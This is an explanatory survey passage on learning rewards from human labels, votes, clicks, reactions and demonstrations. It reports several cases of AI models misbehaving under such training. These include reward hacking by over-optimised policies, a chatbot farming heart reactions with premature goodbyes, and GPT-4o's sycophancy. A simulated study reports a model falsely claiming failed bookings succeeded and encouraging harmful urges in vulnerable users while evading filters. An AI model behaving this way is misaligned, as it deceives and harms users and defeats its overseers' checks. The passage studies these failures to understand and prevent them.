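Showing a judge human labels as examples can also improve its later decisions. Liu and colleagues at Skywork AI did this on a much larger scale. They collected 40 million pairs from public datasets and kept 26 million to train the Skywork-Reward-V2 series of reward models.

They began with a smaller pool of about a million pairs. People labelled some of these, and the team tested its current reward model on their labels. For each pair the model got wrong, the team retrieved up to eight similar pairs from the pool. For each pair it got right, they retrieved 8(1 − p) similar pairs, rounded up, where p was the model's confidence in its answer. That meant four pairs at 60% confidence and one at 90%. A group of language models read similar examples with human labels, then labelled the retrieved pairs. The team retrained the reward model and repeated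 the process eight times.

The remaining tens of millions of pairs already had labels of uncertain quality, which nobody checked by hand. To filter them, the team trained a second reward model only on labels that people had verified. They kept a pair if its original label agreed with this model and with either the language models or the best reward model from the first stage.

Filtering new pairs with human labels raised a reward model's average benchmark score by 2.3 points, compared with 0.1 points from language models alone. But much of the benefit depended on how carefully people worked. In another test, the score rose from 71.0 to 71.4 when annotators saw only the conversation and the two answers, to 72.1 when they also had notes on what a good answer should contain, and to 74.2 with the full procedure, in which they looked up facts and had a language model run code.

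Liu and colleagues also checked several labelling methods against the verified human labels. On questions with fairly objective answers, language models' labels matched the verified ones 75% of the time when the models worked alone, and 93% when they were given human guidance and similar examples. Labels from people without language-model tools matched 81% of the time. This comparison favours the guided language models, because the annotators who made the verified labels had used such tools.

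The best of the standard models has 8 billion parameters and averaged 85.8% on the seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8% for the previous best open reward model, which has 70 billion. The new model was also better for training policies. A Llama policy of the same size averaged 33.2 on four chat benchmarks after supervised fine-tuning. It averaged 40.9 after reinforcement learning with the new reward model and 31.6 after reinforcement learning with an earlier Skywork reward model. The new model had far more training data as well as better labels, so these results don't show how much the human work contributed.

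Liu and colleagues report that people verified fewer than 500,000 pairs. Fewer than 20 annotators together completed 2,000 to 3,000 pairs a week for about nine months, which suggests a total of around 100,000. Either total is a small share of the 26 million pairs, but more than many projects could afford.

### Correcting the judge while the policy trains

In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) keep correcting the judge during training, because even a corrected dataset becomes outdated as the policy changes. They train the policy on a proxy reward until over-optimisation begins, collect an expert's written feedback on new outputs, update the proxy and continue.

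They tested this on two tasks that have no simple check. Qwen3-8B wrote short stories, and Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote plans for experiments in AI alignment research. In each task, the proxy judge and the policy started as the same model. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.1 for stories and Opus 4.5 for plans, stood in for the human expert. It wrote a detailed critique of each output and scored it out of 100.

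In the version that changes only the proxy's prompt, Opus reads 10 outputs with its own critiques and the proxy's, and writes a rubric that explains how to grade. For stories, one cycle works as follows:

1. Generate 20 rubrics and keep the three that agree best with the expert on 800 outputs.
2. Train the policy for 50 steps on the proxy's scores with these rubrics.
3. Have the expert grade 100 new outputs. If the average has not fallen by a standard deviation or more, train for another 50 steps. Otherwise, collect new feedback and write new rubrics.

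Stopping in time matters because Ye and Benton found over-optimisation hard to reverse. The checks also take most of the expert's effort, since writing a rubric needs only 10 graded outputs, while choosing and monitoring the rubrics needs hundreds.

In the other version, they fine-tune the proxy to reproduce the expert's critiques and scores. This proxy is harder to exploit, so they update it at fixed intervals instead of waiting for the expert's score to fall.

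They measure success by the share of a performance gap that each method closes. The gap is between the starting policy and one trained directly on the expert's scores, and it was 39 points for stories and 18 for plans. Training directly on the expert's scores takes on the order of 100,000 graded outputs.

| Proxy | Expert samples for stories | Gap closed | Expert samples for plans | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
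| Original prompt | Only to decide when to stop | 8% | Only to decide when to stop | 39% |
| Rubrics | About 3,000 | Up to 35% | About 1/30 of direct training | About 35% |
| Fine-tuned, less feedback | 3,000, then 1,500 per update | About 80% | 3,000, then 1,500 per update | 100% |
| Fine-tuned, more feedback | 20,000, then 10,000 per update | 100% | 6,000, then 3,000 per update | 100% |

Rubrics helped the weaker model, but for Haiku they did no better than the original prompt. Even for stories, nearly all the improvement came before the first update. Fine-tuning worked much better. Ye and Benton calculate that it closed the full gap with a third as many samples as direct training needed on stories, and a tenth as many on plans. They also calculate that it closed about 80% of the gap on stories with up to 20 times fewer samples than direct training.

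The written critiques mattered more than the scores. A proxy trained only on scores led to over-optimisation within 200 steps of every update, even with as much data as the largest fine-tuning run. A proxy that learned from the critiques without seeing the scores did as well as one that learned from both. Critiques explain why an output is good or bad, which may make it harder for the proxy to rely on a superficial pattern.

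New feedback on the policy's latest outputs also helped. When Ye and Benton restarted the story policy from the beginning, proxies from the second and third rounds of feedback closed the full gap, but the proxy from the first round, which was based only on the original policy's stories, did not. Having the expert critique the outputs whose proxy scores varied most, or those on which the proxy and expert disagreed most, produced no better rubrics than selecting outputs at random.

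Providing this many samples would still be demanding for people, since 3,000 critiques would take 500 hours at 10 minutes each. Opus was probably more consistent than a group of human experts would be, though its scores for the same story varied by 4 to 5 points. Each method had only one or two training runs.

### Repairing a hand-written reward

The cheap judge doesn't have to be a model. In robotics and control, it is often a formula that an engineer wrote and that a policy has learned to exploit. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, keep the formula and use comparisons to learn a correction:

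corrected reward = formula + g,

where g is a neural network that starts at zero. Their method, Preference-Based Reward Repair, trains a policy on the current reward and pairs its behaviour with that of a reference policy, such as one that imitates a few human examples. Someone chooses the better behaviour in each pair, the method updates g, and the cycle repeats.

In one task, a fleet of automated cars is meant to keep traffic flowing on a highway. The formula rewards average speed, so the cars learn to block other vehicles at the on-ramp. Suppose the formula gives 10 points for blocking the ramp and 7 for letting cars merge, and the labeller prefers merging. Ordinary preference training could correct this either by raising the score for merging above 10 or by lowering the score for blocking below 7.

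Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues add two penalties to the usual Bradley–Terry loss. When the formula already ranks a pair correctly, one penalty keeps g close to zero for both behaviours. When the formula ranks the pair wrongly, the other keeps g close to zero for the preferred behaviour only, so in the example the method would tend to lower the score for blocking the ramp, perhaps to 6. This is useful because the reference policy may be mediocre, and raising the score of everything it does would reward its mistakes. Both penalties shrink over time, so the method can eventually raise scores that the formula set too low.

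They tested the method on traffic control, pandemic restrictions, insulin treatment and a simple gardening game, with labels simulated from the true reward. In all four tasks, it matched or beat every alternative, including learning a reward from scratch. After only two updates, it was clearly ahead in every task except traffic control, where it matched learning from scratch. It also did better than a similar correction method that chose pairs by uncertainty and had no reference policy for comparison. The method worked even with a random reference policy.

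Training a policy on the repaired reward for longer gave equal or better results in the traffic and pandemic tasks. In the insulin task, longer training eventually made the treatment worse, so a policy can still exploit flaws that the comparisons did not reveal.

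## Can votes, clicks and ratings stand in for labels?

Votes, clicks and ratings can replace only some labels. A reward model can learn a good deal from forum votes about which answers are correct, and a developer who starts with them needs fewer paid comparisons. Signals from ordinary chatbot use are harder to interpret, because they depend on people's habits as well as their opinion of the answer. In the best-documented cases, chatbots trained on users' reactions got more approval but became less helpful or less honest.

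### From forum votes to comparisons

On Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, readers vote answers up or down, and the person who asked can accept one of them. Any two answers to the same question with different votes form a comparison without a paid labeller. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), by Askell and colleagues at Anthropic, was an early attempt to use such data for a general assistant. Each answer's score was log₂(1 + upvotes), rounded to a whole number, plus one point if the asker had accepted it. Under this rule, three more upvotes add two points to an answer that had none, but add nothing to an answer that had 100.

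Preference model pretraining adds a stage between a language model's ordinary training and its fine-tuning on human comparisons. The model first learns from millions of pairs, including 5.8 million from Stack Exchange, and then from the small set of comparisons that a developer has paid for. Askell and colleagues found that the extra stage made reward models more accurate after fine-tuning on 500 or 5,000 comparisons.

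Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), from Alibaba and Fudan University, tested the idea at a much larger scale in *WorldPM*. They first compared three forums by training a 7-billion-parameter model on 800,000 pairs from each. The Stack Exchange model scored 84.4% on RewardBench, the Reddit model 77.0% and the Quora model 69.0%. A model trained only on Stack Exchange's mathematics site scored 83.3%, so much of what it learned from the votes applied outside mathematics. The team then collected about 15 million Stack Exchange pairs and trained Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on them.

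More votes helped with some abilities and not with others:

- On tests of spotting flawed answers, such as well-written ones that miss the question, the loss fell steadily at every model size.
- On questions with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code, the result depended on size. The smallest model didn't improve on any of these tests, the middle one improved on some and got worse on others, and the largest improved on all of them.
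- On tests of subjective preference, more votes brought no lasting improvement at any size, and the loss sometimes rose.

Style partly explains the third result. Forum users somewhat prefer longer answers, and the models at first relied on length even more than the users did. Early in training, a model predicted the votes correctly 82% of the time when the longer answer had won, but only 57% of the time when the shorter one had. The second figure then rose while the first held steady, so the model was learning to rely less on length. Length and formatting affect the judgments of both GPT-4 and visitors to Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two chatbots' answers, so a model that relies less on style scores lower at predicting those judgments. But when Wang, Lin and colleagues corrected for style, more votes still didn't help. They suspect that forum users and these judges also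 disagree about other things.

### How many labels the votes save

To test whether votes reduce the need for labels, the team took models with and without the vote training and fine-tuned them on three preference datasets. The table gives the average accuracy, corrected for style, over the 18 reward model tests they report.

| Comparisons for fine-tuning | 7B, no votes | 7B, votes first | 72B, no votes | 72B, votes first |
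|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7,000 | 75.8% | 78.5% | 78.0% | 81.3% |
| 100,000 | 76.7% | 77.8% | 79.6% | 81.0% |
| 800,000 | 78.6% | 79.9% | 82.0% | 82.3% |

For the larger model, the votes added 3.3 points with 7,000 comparisons and 0.3 with 800,000. With the votes, 7,000 comparisons gave a higher score than 100,000 without them. But the datasets differ in how they were labelled as well as in size. Trained annotators carefully labelled the smallest one and GPT-4 labelled the middle one, although the team calls all three human preference data. The table therefore can't show how many labels of equal quality the votes replace.

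The gain was also uneven. With 7,000 comparisons, the 72-billion-parameter model gained 5.2 points on questions with checkable answers and 1.2 on subjective preferences. Forum votes should therefore be more useful for training a reward model to judge programming help than to judge poetry by readers' taste.

The improvement also led to better choices of answers. When the 7-billion-parameter reward model picked the best of 64 responses, the score on Arena Hard, a chat benchmark judged by an AI, rose from 65.9 to 70.3 with 7,000 comparisons and from 72.4 to 74.6 with 800,000.

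### Using what people write

Most text on the internet has no votes, but it may still show what its writer considers a good answer. Tan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Implicit Preferences from User-Generated Content*, turn such text into comparisons with a method called PUGC:

1. A language model reads a text, such as a book review, and writes a question that a reader might have.
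2. The same model checks that the text contains enough information to answer the question, and discards the question if not.
3. The policy writes several answers.
4. A judge model scores each answer, with the original text as a reference.
5. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers become a pair for DPO.

A 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, trained using a judge that had 60,000 texts as references, reached a win rate of 35.9% on AlpacaEval 2. When the same judge worked without references, on questions from a standard dataset, the resulting policy reached 26.6%. For a less polished version of Mistral, the difference was only 2 points. In a separate check on 202 pairs, the judge's agreement with GPT-4 Turbo was about 8 points higher when it had the reference text.

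Here people contribute knowledge more than preferences. A review of a novel gives the judge information about the plot, which helps it catch invented details, but nobody has said which answer they prefer. This is consistent with the results of Tan and colleagues, who found large gains for general knowledge and history but none for mathematics and programming. The method still depends on the judge's own preferences for everything the text leaves open.

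### What an uncopied answer means

Chatbot users give implicit feedback, without intending to rate anything, when they copy an answer, share it or move on. Such feedback is plentiful, but it reflects both whether users liked an answer and whether they acted on it. Someone who doesn't copy an answer may have disliked it, or may have learned what they wanted from reading it and closed the window.

Suppose that 70% of a chatbot's answers satisfy the user, both for factual questions and in casual chat. Satisfied users copy 50% of factual answers but 5% of chat answers, and dissatisfied users never copy. Out of 100 factual answers, users copy 35, and 35 of the other 65 (54%) are satisfactory. Out of 100 chat answers, users copy an average of 3.5, and 66.5 of the other 96.5 (69%) are satisfactory. A reward model that treated every uncopied answer as bad would be wrong about most of them. It would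 also score factual answers ten times as high as chat answers, although users liked both equally.

*Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for this problem called ImplicitRM. It sorts answers into four groups by whether the user liked the answer and whether they were inclined to act. The last two columns apply the method's formulas to the example, assuming that dissatisfied users are as inclined to act as satisfied ones.

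| Liked | Disposed to act | Copied | Share of uncopied factual answers | Share of uncopied chat answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | – | – |
| No | Yes | No | 23% | 2% |
| Yes | No | No | 54% | 69% |
| No | No | No | 23% | 30% |

The method trains two small networks on top of a frozen language model. One predicts the chance r that the user liked the answer, and the other predicts the chance t that the user was disposed to act. The chance of a copy is then r × t. For each answer, the method computes a weight w, its current estimate of the chance that the user liked it:

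- w = 1 if the user copied the answer
- w = r(1 − t) / (1 − rt) if not.

It then trains the first network on the loss

−w log r − (1 − w) log(1 − r).

An uncopied answer thus counts partly as a good example and partly as a bad one. With r = 0.7 and t = 0.5, w is 0.35/0.65, the 54% from the example. The second network's loss has the same form, with r and t swapped in the weight. The method recomputes the weights after each update. At the end, it keeps the first network as the reward model and discards the second.

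### Can the data separate liking from habit?

Wang, Yang and colleagues prove that this loss is unbiased, meaning that on average it equals the loss computed from users' true opinions. But they assume that the weights are already correct, and the weights depend on r and t, the two quantities the method is meant to learn.

Copying data alone can't supply r and t, because it determines only their product. A copy rate of 35% fits r = 0.7 and t = 0.5 as well as it fits r = 0.5 and t = 0.7. Suppose the first pair is correct but the method starts from the second. It gives each copied answer a weight of 1 and each uncopied answer a weight of 0.15/0.65, or 0.23. The average weight over all answers is then 0.35 × 1 + 0.65 × 0.23 = 0.5, which equals the starting value of r, so training leaves r unchanged. The same happens for every pair whose product is 0.35.

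The two losses are also mirror images. Both networks have the same design and read the same text, so nothing in the method determines which one learns what users like and which learns when they copy. That would take outside information. For example, a developer could ask 200 users of each kind whether they were satisfied, which would estimate r to within about 6 or 7 percentage points and so determine t as well. Implicit feedback would then add to a small set of direct ratings, not replace it.

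The experiments don't resolve the question, because the feedback was simulated. The team took three public datasets with explicit ratings, marked each answer as good or bad, and simulated which answers users copied. Every good answer was equally likely to be copied, whatever its subject. The simulation therefore left out the problem that motivates the method, which is that people copy facts more readily than conversation.

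Under these conditions, ImplicitRM recovered the hidden ratings better than 15 alternatives. On a dataset about safety, its scores explained 79% of the variation in the ratings, compared with 75% for the best alternative and 55% for a reward model that treated uncopied answers as bad. On a dataset about helpfulness, the figures were 31%, 28% and 12%. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen policy trained on ImplicitRM's safety reward answered 93% of a set of harmful requests safely, compared with 84% when the reward model treated uncopied answers as bad. But the simulated users copied only safe answers, whereas a real person who asks for instructions to write malware is more likely to copy an answer that contains them.

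### Mouse movements and gaze

How people read an answer may reveal more than whether they copy it. For *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) built a website that recorded users' mouse positions and estimated their gaze positions through their webcams about ten times a second. Their dataset has 1,336 questions from 59 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. For 695 of these questions, the workers saw two chatbots' answers side by side and chose one.

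The answers came from strong models, so the choices were hard to predict from the text. Reward models given only the text were right about 55% of the time. A random forest, which combines the votes of many small decision trees, was right 64% of the time when it also used mouse and gaze data. Its accuracy fell to 63% without the gaze data and to 61% without the mouse data. People tended to spend more time on the answer they preferred and to read further into it. Mouse data was most informative for long answers, because people had to move the mouse to scroll through them.

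The gain is probably smaller than 9 points. Chang and colleagues chose the 50 most useful features using all the data, including the questions they later tested the model on, which tends to inflate accuracy. Without this selection, the random forest scored 61%.

They also used the predictions as labels for DPO on eight models with roughly 1 to 4 billion parameters. GPT-4.1 mini scored the trained models' answers on a scale of 1 to 10. Compared with supervised fine-tuning alone, labels predicted from text raised the average score by 0.12, and labels predicted from text and mouse data raised it by 0.35. Adding gaze data lowered the gain to 0.19. The workers' actual choices raised the score by only 0.11, but the team trained on them with a different loss that couldn't take confidence into account.

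This kind of model can't score an answer until a person has read it, so it can't guide reinforcement learning or best-of-N sampling by itself. It can supply labels, but a developer would still need some explicit choices to train it. The team also warns that tracking people's eye or mouse movements without their consent would invade their privacy.

### Training a chatbot on heart reactions

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), Meta tested user feedback on a real product, its chatbot, using the heart emoji that people can attach to a reply. Only about 0.1% of replies receive one. The team chose the heart over the thumbs-up because it was a slightly better predictor of whether new users were still active in their second week.

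An 8-billion-parameter model was trained to predict the chance that a user would give a reply a heart, using a million replies of which 10% had one. Its average score for a version of the chatbot was a very good forecast of how often real users gave that version hearts. Across ten versions, none of them trained to win hearts, the correlation was 0.95.

The team then trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on three rewards at once, for helpfulness, safety and hearts. They kept the weights on helpfulness and safety fixed, varied the weight on hearts, and tested each version on at least a million prompts from real users.

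| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Because hearts are rare, a 28% increase means about 280 more hearts per million replies. The smaller gain is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 19%. Safety scores fell somewhat in both versions.

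The chatbot became more cheerful and started to say goodbye too early. People often leave a heart as they end a conversation, and in the training data a reply containing "bye" was twice as likely as average to get one. The reward model learned this, and the policy exploited it. In one conversation, the version with the highest weight answered a series of meaningless messages with repeated farewells. It also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

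This is the ambiguity between liking and habit in a real product. A goodbye makes a satisfied person more likely to react, without making the reply more satisfying. The problem did not show up in the 0.95 correlation because none of the ten earlier versions had been trained to exploit the difference. Han and colleagues also found that the reward model gave low scores to some justified refusals, since people rarely send a heart when a chatbot refuses a request. Filtering the training data hardly helped, so they relied on the separate safety reward to compensate.

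### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known failure of user feedback is an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 24 and 25 April 2025. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning it tried to please users at the expense of honesty. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on the night of 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

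The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. It also believes that ratings can favour agreeable answers. It did not publish an experiment that isolates the effect of the ratings.

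OpenAI had tested the model before release. Automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but no test measured sycophancy, and the company released the model because the users had responded well. The user trial was a poor safeguard because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as the new reward, so if people approve of flattery, a flattering model does well in both training and testing.

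User ratings of Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, suggest that this problem is general. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) searched more than 500,000 rated interactions for conversations that could reduce users' control over their own lives, for example by confirming a false belief or making a personal decision for them. Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. The thumbs-up rate was also higher when users appeared to have adopted a false belief and acted on it, but lower when they had acted on Claude's advice and regretted it, so people seem to give lower ratings when they notice the harm.

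The same study tested a standard reward model, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Using this model to choose the best of up to 32 responses barely changed the rate of such behaviour, so the model did not share the strong tilt in the raw ratings, but did not correct for it either. The test used 360 artificial prompts designed to provoke the behaviour, and the ratings came only from people who chose to give them.

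Paid comparisons can also reward flattery. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites a study of 11 models, which found that the models protected users' self-image far more than people do and that preference datasets reward this behavior. The paper also notes conflicting evidence on whether models are sycophantic before any training on feedback.

### Learning whom to manipulate

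Before the GPT-4o update, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) had shown in simulation how severe this could become. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model over repeated rounds on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. The model had already received safety training and at first behaved well in almost every setting.

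In one task, the model tried to book a ticket with a tool that always failed. The simulated users could not see the failure and disliked hearing about errors, so the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to talk people out of the trip. In another task, users asked a therapy chatbot about harmful urges, such as going back to drugs, and rewarded encouragement, and within a few rounds the model was encouraging those urges.

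Most real users wouldn't reward such advice, so the team repeated the therapy experiment with only a small share of users who would. Background information on these users suggested they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Even when they made up only 2% of users, the model learned to recognise them and gave them harmful advice while treating everyone else properly. An average over all users would hardly show this behaviour, and standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often missed it too.

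The obvious defences worked only partly. Mixing safety data into the training improved the model's scores on safety tests but barely changed its behaviour in these tasks. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped more, but in some cases the model being trained learned subtler manipulation that the filter didn't catch.

The closest later work, *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025), also relies on simulation. It reports that models became misaligned when trained to compete for simulated audiences. It is unclear how well this applies to real people, because simulated users respond differently. *PRISM-X* (2026) found that simulated users were more sycophantic than the chatbots they talked to, while real users were less sycophantic than the chatbots. The user's and the chatbot's sycophancy reinforced each other in real conversations, but in simulated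 ones the chatbot became less sycophantic when the user became more so. Experiments with simulated users could therefore overstate or understate the danger.

### Limiting the damage

OpenAI's remedies for GPT-4o's sycophancy mostly concern testing. The company promised to measure sycophancy before each release, to give more weight to expert testers, and to hold back a model that behaves badly even if users in a trial like it. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company also promised to change how it trains models and to give long-term satisfaction much more weight than immediate reactions.

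Long-term satisfaction is a better target in principle, because people may not regret a chatbot's advice until weeks later. But Han and colleagues found that slow signals, such as whether people keep using the chatbot, are much harder to predict from a single reply. People may also return to a chatbot because they have become dependent on it.

Another option is to change how the rewards combine. Adding them, as Meta did, lets a policy make up for a less helpful reply by getting more hearts. Han and colleagues suggest, but have not yet tested, counting the hearts only when a reply already scores well on helpfulness. A goodbye could then still earn a reward at the end of a conversation, but not in the middle.

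## How can a reward be inferred from examples of good behaviour?

Inverse reinforcement learning takes an expert's examples of good behaviour and looks for a reward under which they score higher than the other things the expert could have done. A policy trained on that reward can match the expert, but many different rewards fit the same examples, and some would mislead a policy in a new setting. Doing better than the expert usually takes more information, such as a ranking of the examples.

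Imitating the examples directly, as supervised fine-tuning does, is simpler than inferring a reward. In robotics this is called behavioural cloning, and it tends to need many examples because a small mistake takes the policy into a situation the expert never faced, where it makes a larger mistake. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) gives this weakness as a reason to look for other methods. A reward can also carry over to situations where copying would fail. In the motorway driving example from *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004), repeating an expert's exact path is useless because the traffic is different every time, but a reward for keeping a safe distance still applies.

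### Matching the expert's averages

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Ng and Russell worked out which rewards make a given policy optimal. A great many do, so they suggested picking one that separates the expert's policy from worse ones as widely as possible.

Abbeel and Ng then showed that a policy can do as well as the expert even if nobody finds the right reward. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as being in the middle lane or being too close to the car in front. A policy's average reward then depends only on its average features:

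average reward = w₁ × (average of feature 1) + w₂ × (average of feature 2) + …

Suppose the expert spends 70% of the time in the middle lane and 2% too close to another car. A policy with the same two averages earns the same reward as the expert, whatever the weights are. If each of a policy's averages is within 0.05 of the expert's, and the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1, the rewards differ by at most 0.05.

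Their algorithm brings the averages together in rounds:

1. Start with any policy and measure its average features.
2. Find the weights under which the expert beats every policy so far by the widest margin.
3. Stop if the margin is tiny. Otherwise, train a new policy on those weights by reinforcement learning, measure its averages and go back to step 2.

Often no single policy from these rounds matches the expert, but a mixture of them does. Before each drive, the system picks one policy at random, with probabilities chosen to bring the overall averages as close to the expert's as possible.

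Abbeel and Ng also prove how many demonstrations are enough. By their formula, with 10 features and rewards between −1 and 1, about 12,000 demonstrations are enough in the worst case to be 95% sure of losing no more than 0.1 points per step. The guarantee depends on having the right features. If courtesy to merging drivers matters but isn't one of the features, a policy can match the demonstrator's average on every feature and still produce rude driving.

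### Allowing for inconsistent experts

Real experts are inconsistent, so there may be no reward that makes all their choices the best ones. Many different mixtures of policies can also have the same average features, and Abbeel and Ng's method gives no reason to prefer one of them. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, address both problems. Of all the ways to spread probability over possible paths that match the expert's averages, they take the one with the highest entropy, which means that it favours no path more than the averages require. This gives

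P(path) = exp(reward of path) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. It is the optimal-policy formula with β = 1 and a starting policy that treats all paths alike. The odds between any two paths are the same as in the Bradley–Terry model, so the expert usually picks good paths but sometimes picks worse ones.

To fit the reward, the method adjusts the weights until the demonstrated paths are as probable as possible. The slope of the log-probability with respect to each weight is simple:

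(expert's average of the feature) − (model's average of the feature).

If drivers average 6 miles of motorway per trip and the model predicts 4, training raises the reward for motorway driving. Training stops when the predicted average matches the drivers' average, so Abbeel and Ng's guarantee still holds.

Ziebart and colleagues tested this on location data from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, on a map with more than 300,000 road segments. They described each route by 22 features, such as miles of each type of road and the number of left turns. They trained the model on roughly 1,850 trips and used it to predict the routes of 7,403 others. On average, the predicted route shared 78.8% of its distance with the real one, compared with 72.4% for the fastest route by expected travel time. The predicted route matched at least 90% of the distance on 53.0% of trips, compared with 43.1% for the fastest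 route.

An older model that applies the exponential rule to each turn instead of the whole route came close, at 77.7% and 50.8%. However, it can favour one of several equally good routes. If three routes are equally good and two begin with the same turn, the older model gives those two a probability of 25% each and the other 50%, while the maximum entropy model gives all three the same probability.

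### Using a classifier as the reward

These methods need a lot of computation because they solve a planning or reinforcement learning problem again each time the reward changes. They also rely on hand-chosen features. Ho and Ermon avoid both problems with generative adversarial imitation learning, or GAIL. A neural network classifier learns to distinguish the expert's behaviour from the policy's, and the policy receives reward for behaviour that the classifier misclassifies as the expert's. Training alternates between one small update to the classifier and one to the policy.

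*Robust Imitation Learning against Variations in Environment Dynamics* (2022) gives the formula for the ideal classifier, in which the probability that a response came from an expert is how often experts give that kind of response, divided by the sum of the experts' and the policy's frequencies. If experts include a worked example in 60% of their responses and the policy does so in 20%, this probability is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75 for a response with a worked example and 0.4/(0.4 + 0.8) = 0.33 for one without.

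One way to turn these chances into rewards is to take the log-odds, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the chance that an expert wrote the response to the chance that the policy did. The rewards are then log 3 = +1.10 and log 0.5 = −0.69, so the policy learns to give more worked examples. The table shows how the rewards change as it gives more of them.

| Policy's responses with a worked example | Classifier, with example | Classifier, without | Reward, with example | Reward, without |
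|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.75 | 0.33 | +1.10 | −0.69 |
| 40% | 0.60 | 0.40 | +0.41 | −0.41 |
| 60% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 80% | 0.43 | 0.67 | −0.29 | +0.69 |

When the policy matches the experts, the classifier does no better than chance and both rewards are zero. If the policy overshoots, the rewards change sign and push it back. Ho and Ermon's reward is the negative logarithm of the classifier's estimate of the probability that the policy produced the behaviour. It ends at 0.69 instead of zero, but it is likewise the same for both kinds of response.

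The classifier therefore measures how the experts differ from the current policy, not how good a response is. This makes the reward hard to reuse. The final classifier gives every response in the example the same score, so it can't train another policy or pick the best of several answers. An earlier classifier still prefers worked examples, but a policy that only maximised its score would put one in every response. With a KL penalty of β = 1, the first row's rewards would move the original policy from 20% to exactly 60%, but they would move a policy that started at 50% to 86%. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) also cautions that GAIL's rewards may not correspond to a true reward, although they are good enough for matching the expert.

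GAIL, which learns by matching the expert's behaviour, worked well with few demonstrations. Ho and Ermon tested it on nine simulated control tasks, where the experts were policies trained on the true reward. On a scale where random behaviour scores 0% and the expert 100%, GAIL almost always reached at least 70% on the harder tasks, at every dataset size. It fully matched the expert at making a humanoid figure walk, while behavioural cloning never passed 60%. Cloning needed fewer demonstrations than GAIL on one task, Reacher. GAIL also needed about as many attempts in the simulator as training the experts had.

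### Why many rewards fit the same behaviour

The simplest reward that fits any behaviour is zero for everything. Every policy is then equally good, so the expert's is among the best. The maximum entropy model rules out this reward in most cases, because a zero reward would make all routes equally likely, and taxi drivers clearly prefer some to others.

Other wrong rewards are harder to exclude. In *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999), Ng, Harada and Russell studied reward shaping, which adds a bonus for each move from a state s to a state s′:

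bonus = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Here Φ can be any function that gives each state a number, and γ is the factor that discounts later rewards. Suppose γ is 1, and Φ is 5 at one café and 0 everywhere else. A driver who passes the café on the way to work gains 5 points on arriving and loses 5 on leaving. The bonus therefore adds nothing to the total for any route to work, and the best route stays the same. Someone watching commuters can't tell whether their reward includes the bonus. Ng and colleagues proved that shaping never changes which policy is best, and that no other change guarantees this in every environment, apart from rescaling the reward or adding a constant.

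The extra bonus does no harm until someone reuses the reward for a different task. If trips can end anywhere, a car trained on the shaped reward may stop at the café and keep the 5 points. Demonstrations from more varied tasks can prevent this. For example, if drivers were free to end their trip at the café but drove on, that would be evidence against the bonus. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) cites two studies in which combining behaviour from several tasks reduced the ambiguity, and suggests that combining different kinds of data can help for the same reason. In one, Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) have a system act for a person in one task after another. The person gives a demonstration only when the system does worse than they would have, so each demonstration corrects a mistake in the inferred reward. The other, *Identifiability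 in inverse reinforcement learning* by Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, shows that even perfect knowledge of the best behaviour leaves the reward undetermined, and analyses how far the ambiguity shrinks if the expert's choices include the kind of randomness that the maximum entropy model assumes.

### When the expert makes mistakes

Watching an expert do more tasks doesn't help if nobody knows how the expert goes wrong. A chess player who loses a game may want to win but play badly, want to lose and be good at it, or not care and move out of habit. Each explanation combines a reward with a planner, the term Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) use in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* for the rule by which a person turns a reward into actions. They prove that for any behaviour and any reward, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward. Watching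 more games can't show which explanation is right, because the proof holds even if the observer knows what the person would do in every situation. Whatever policy a system then adopts, some reward it can't rule out would make that policy at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake.

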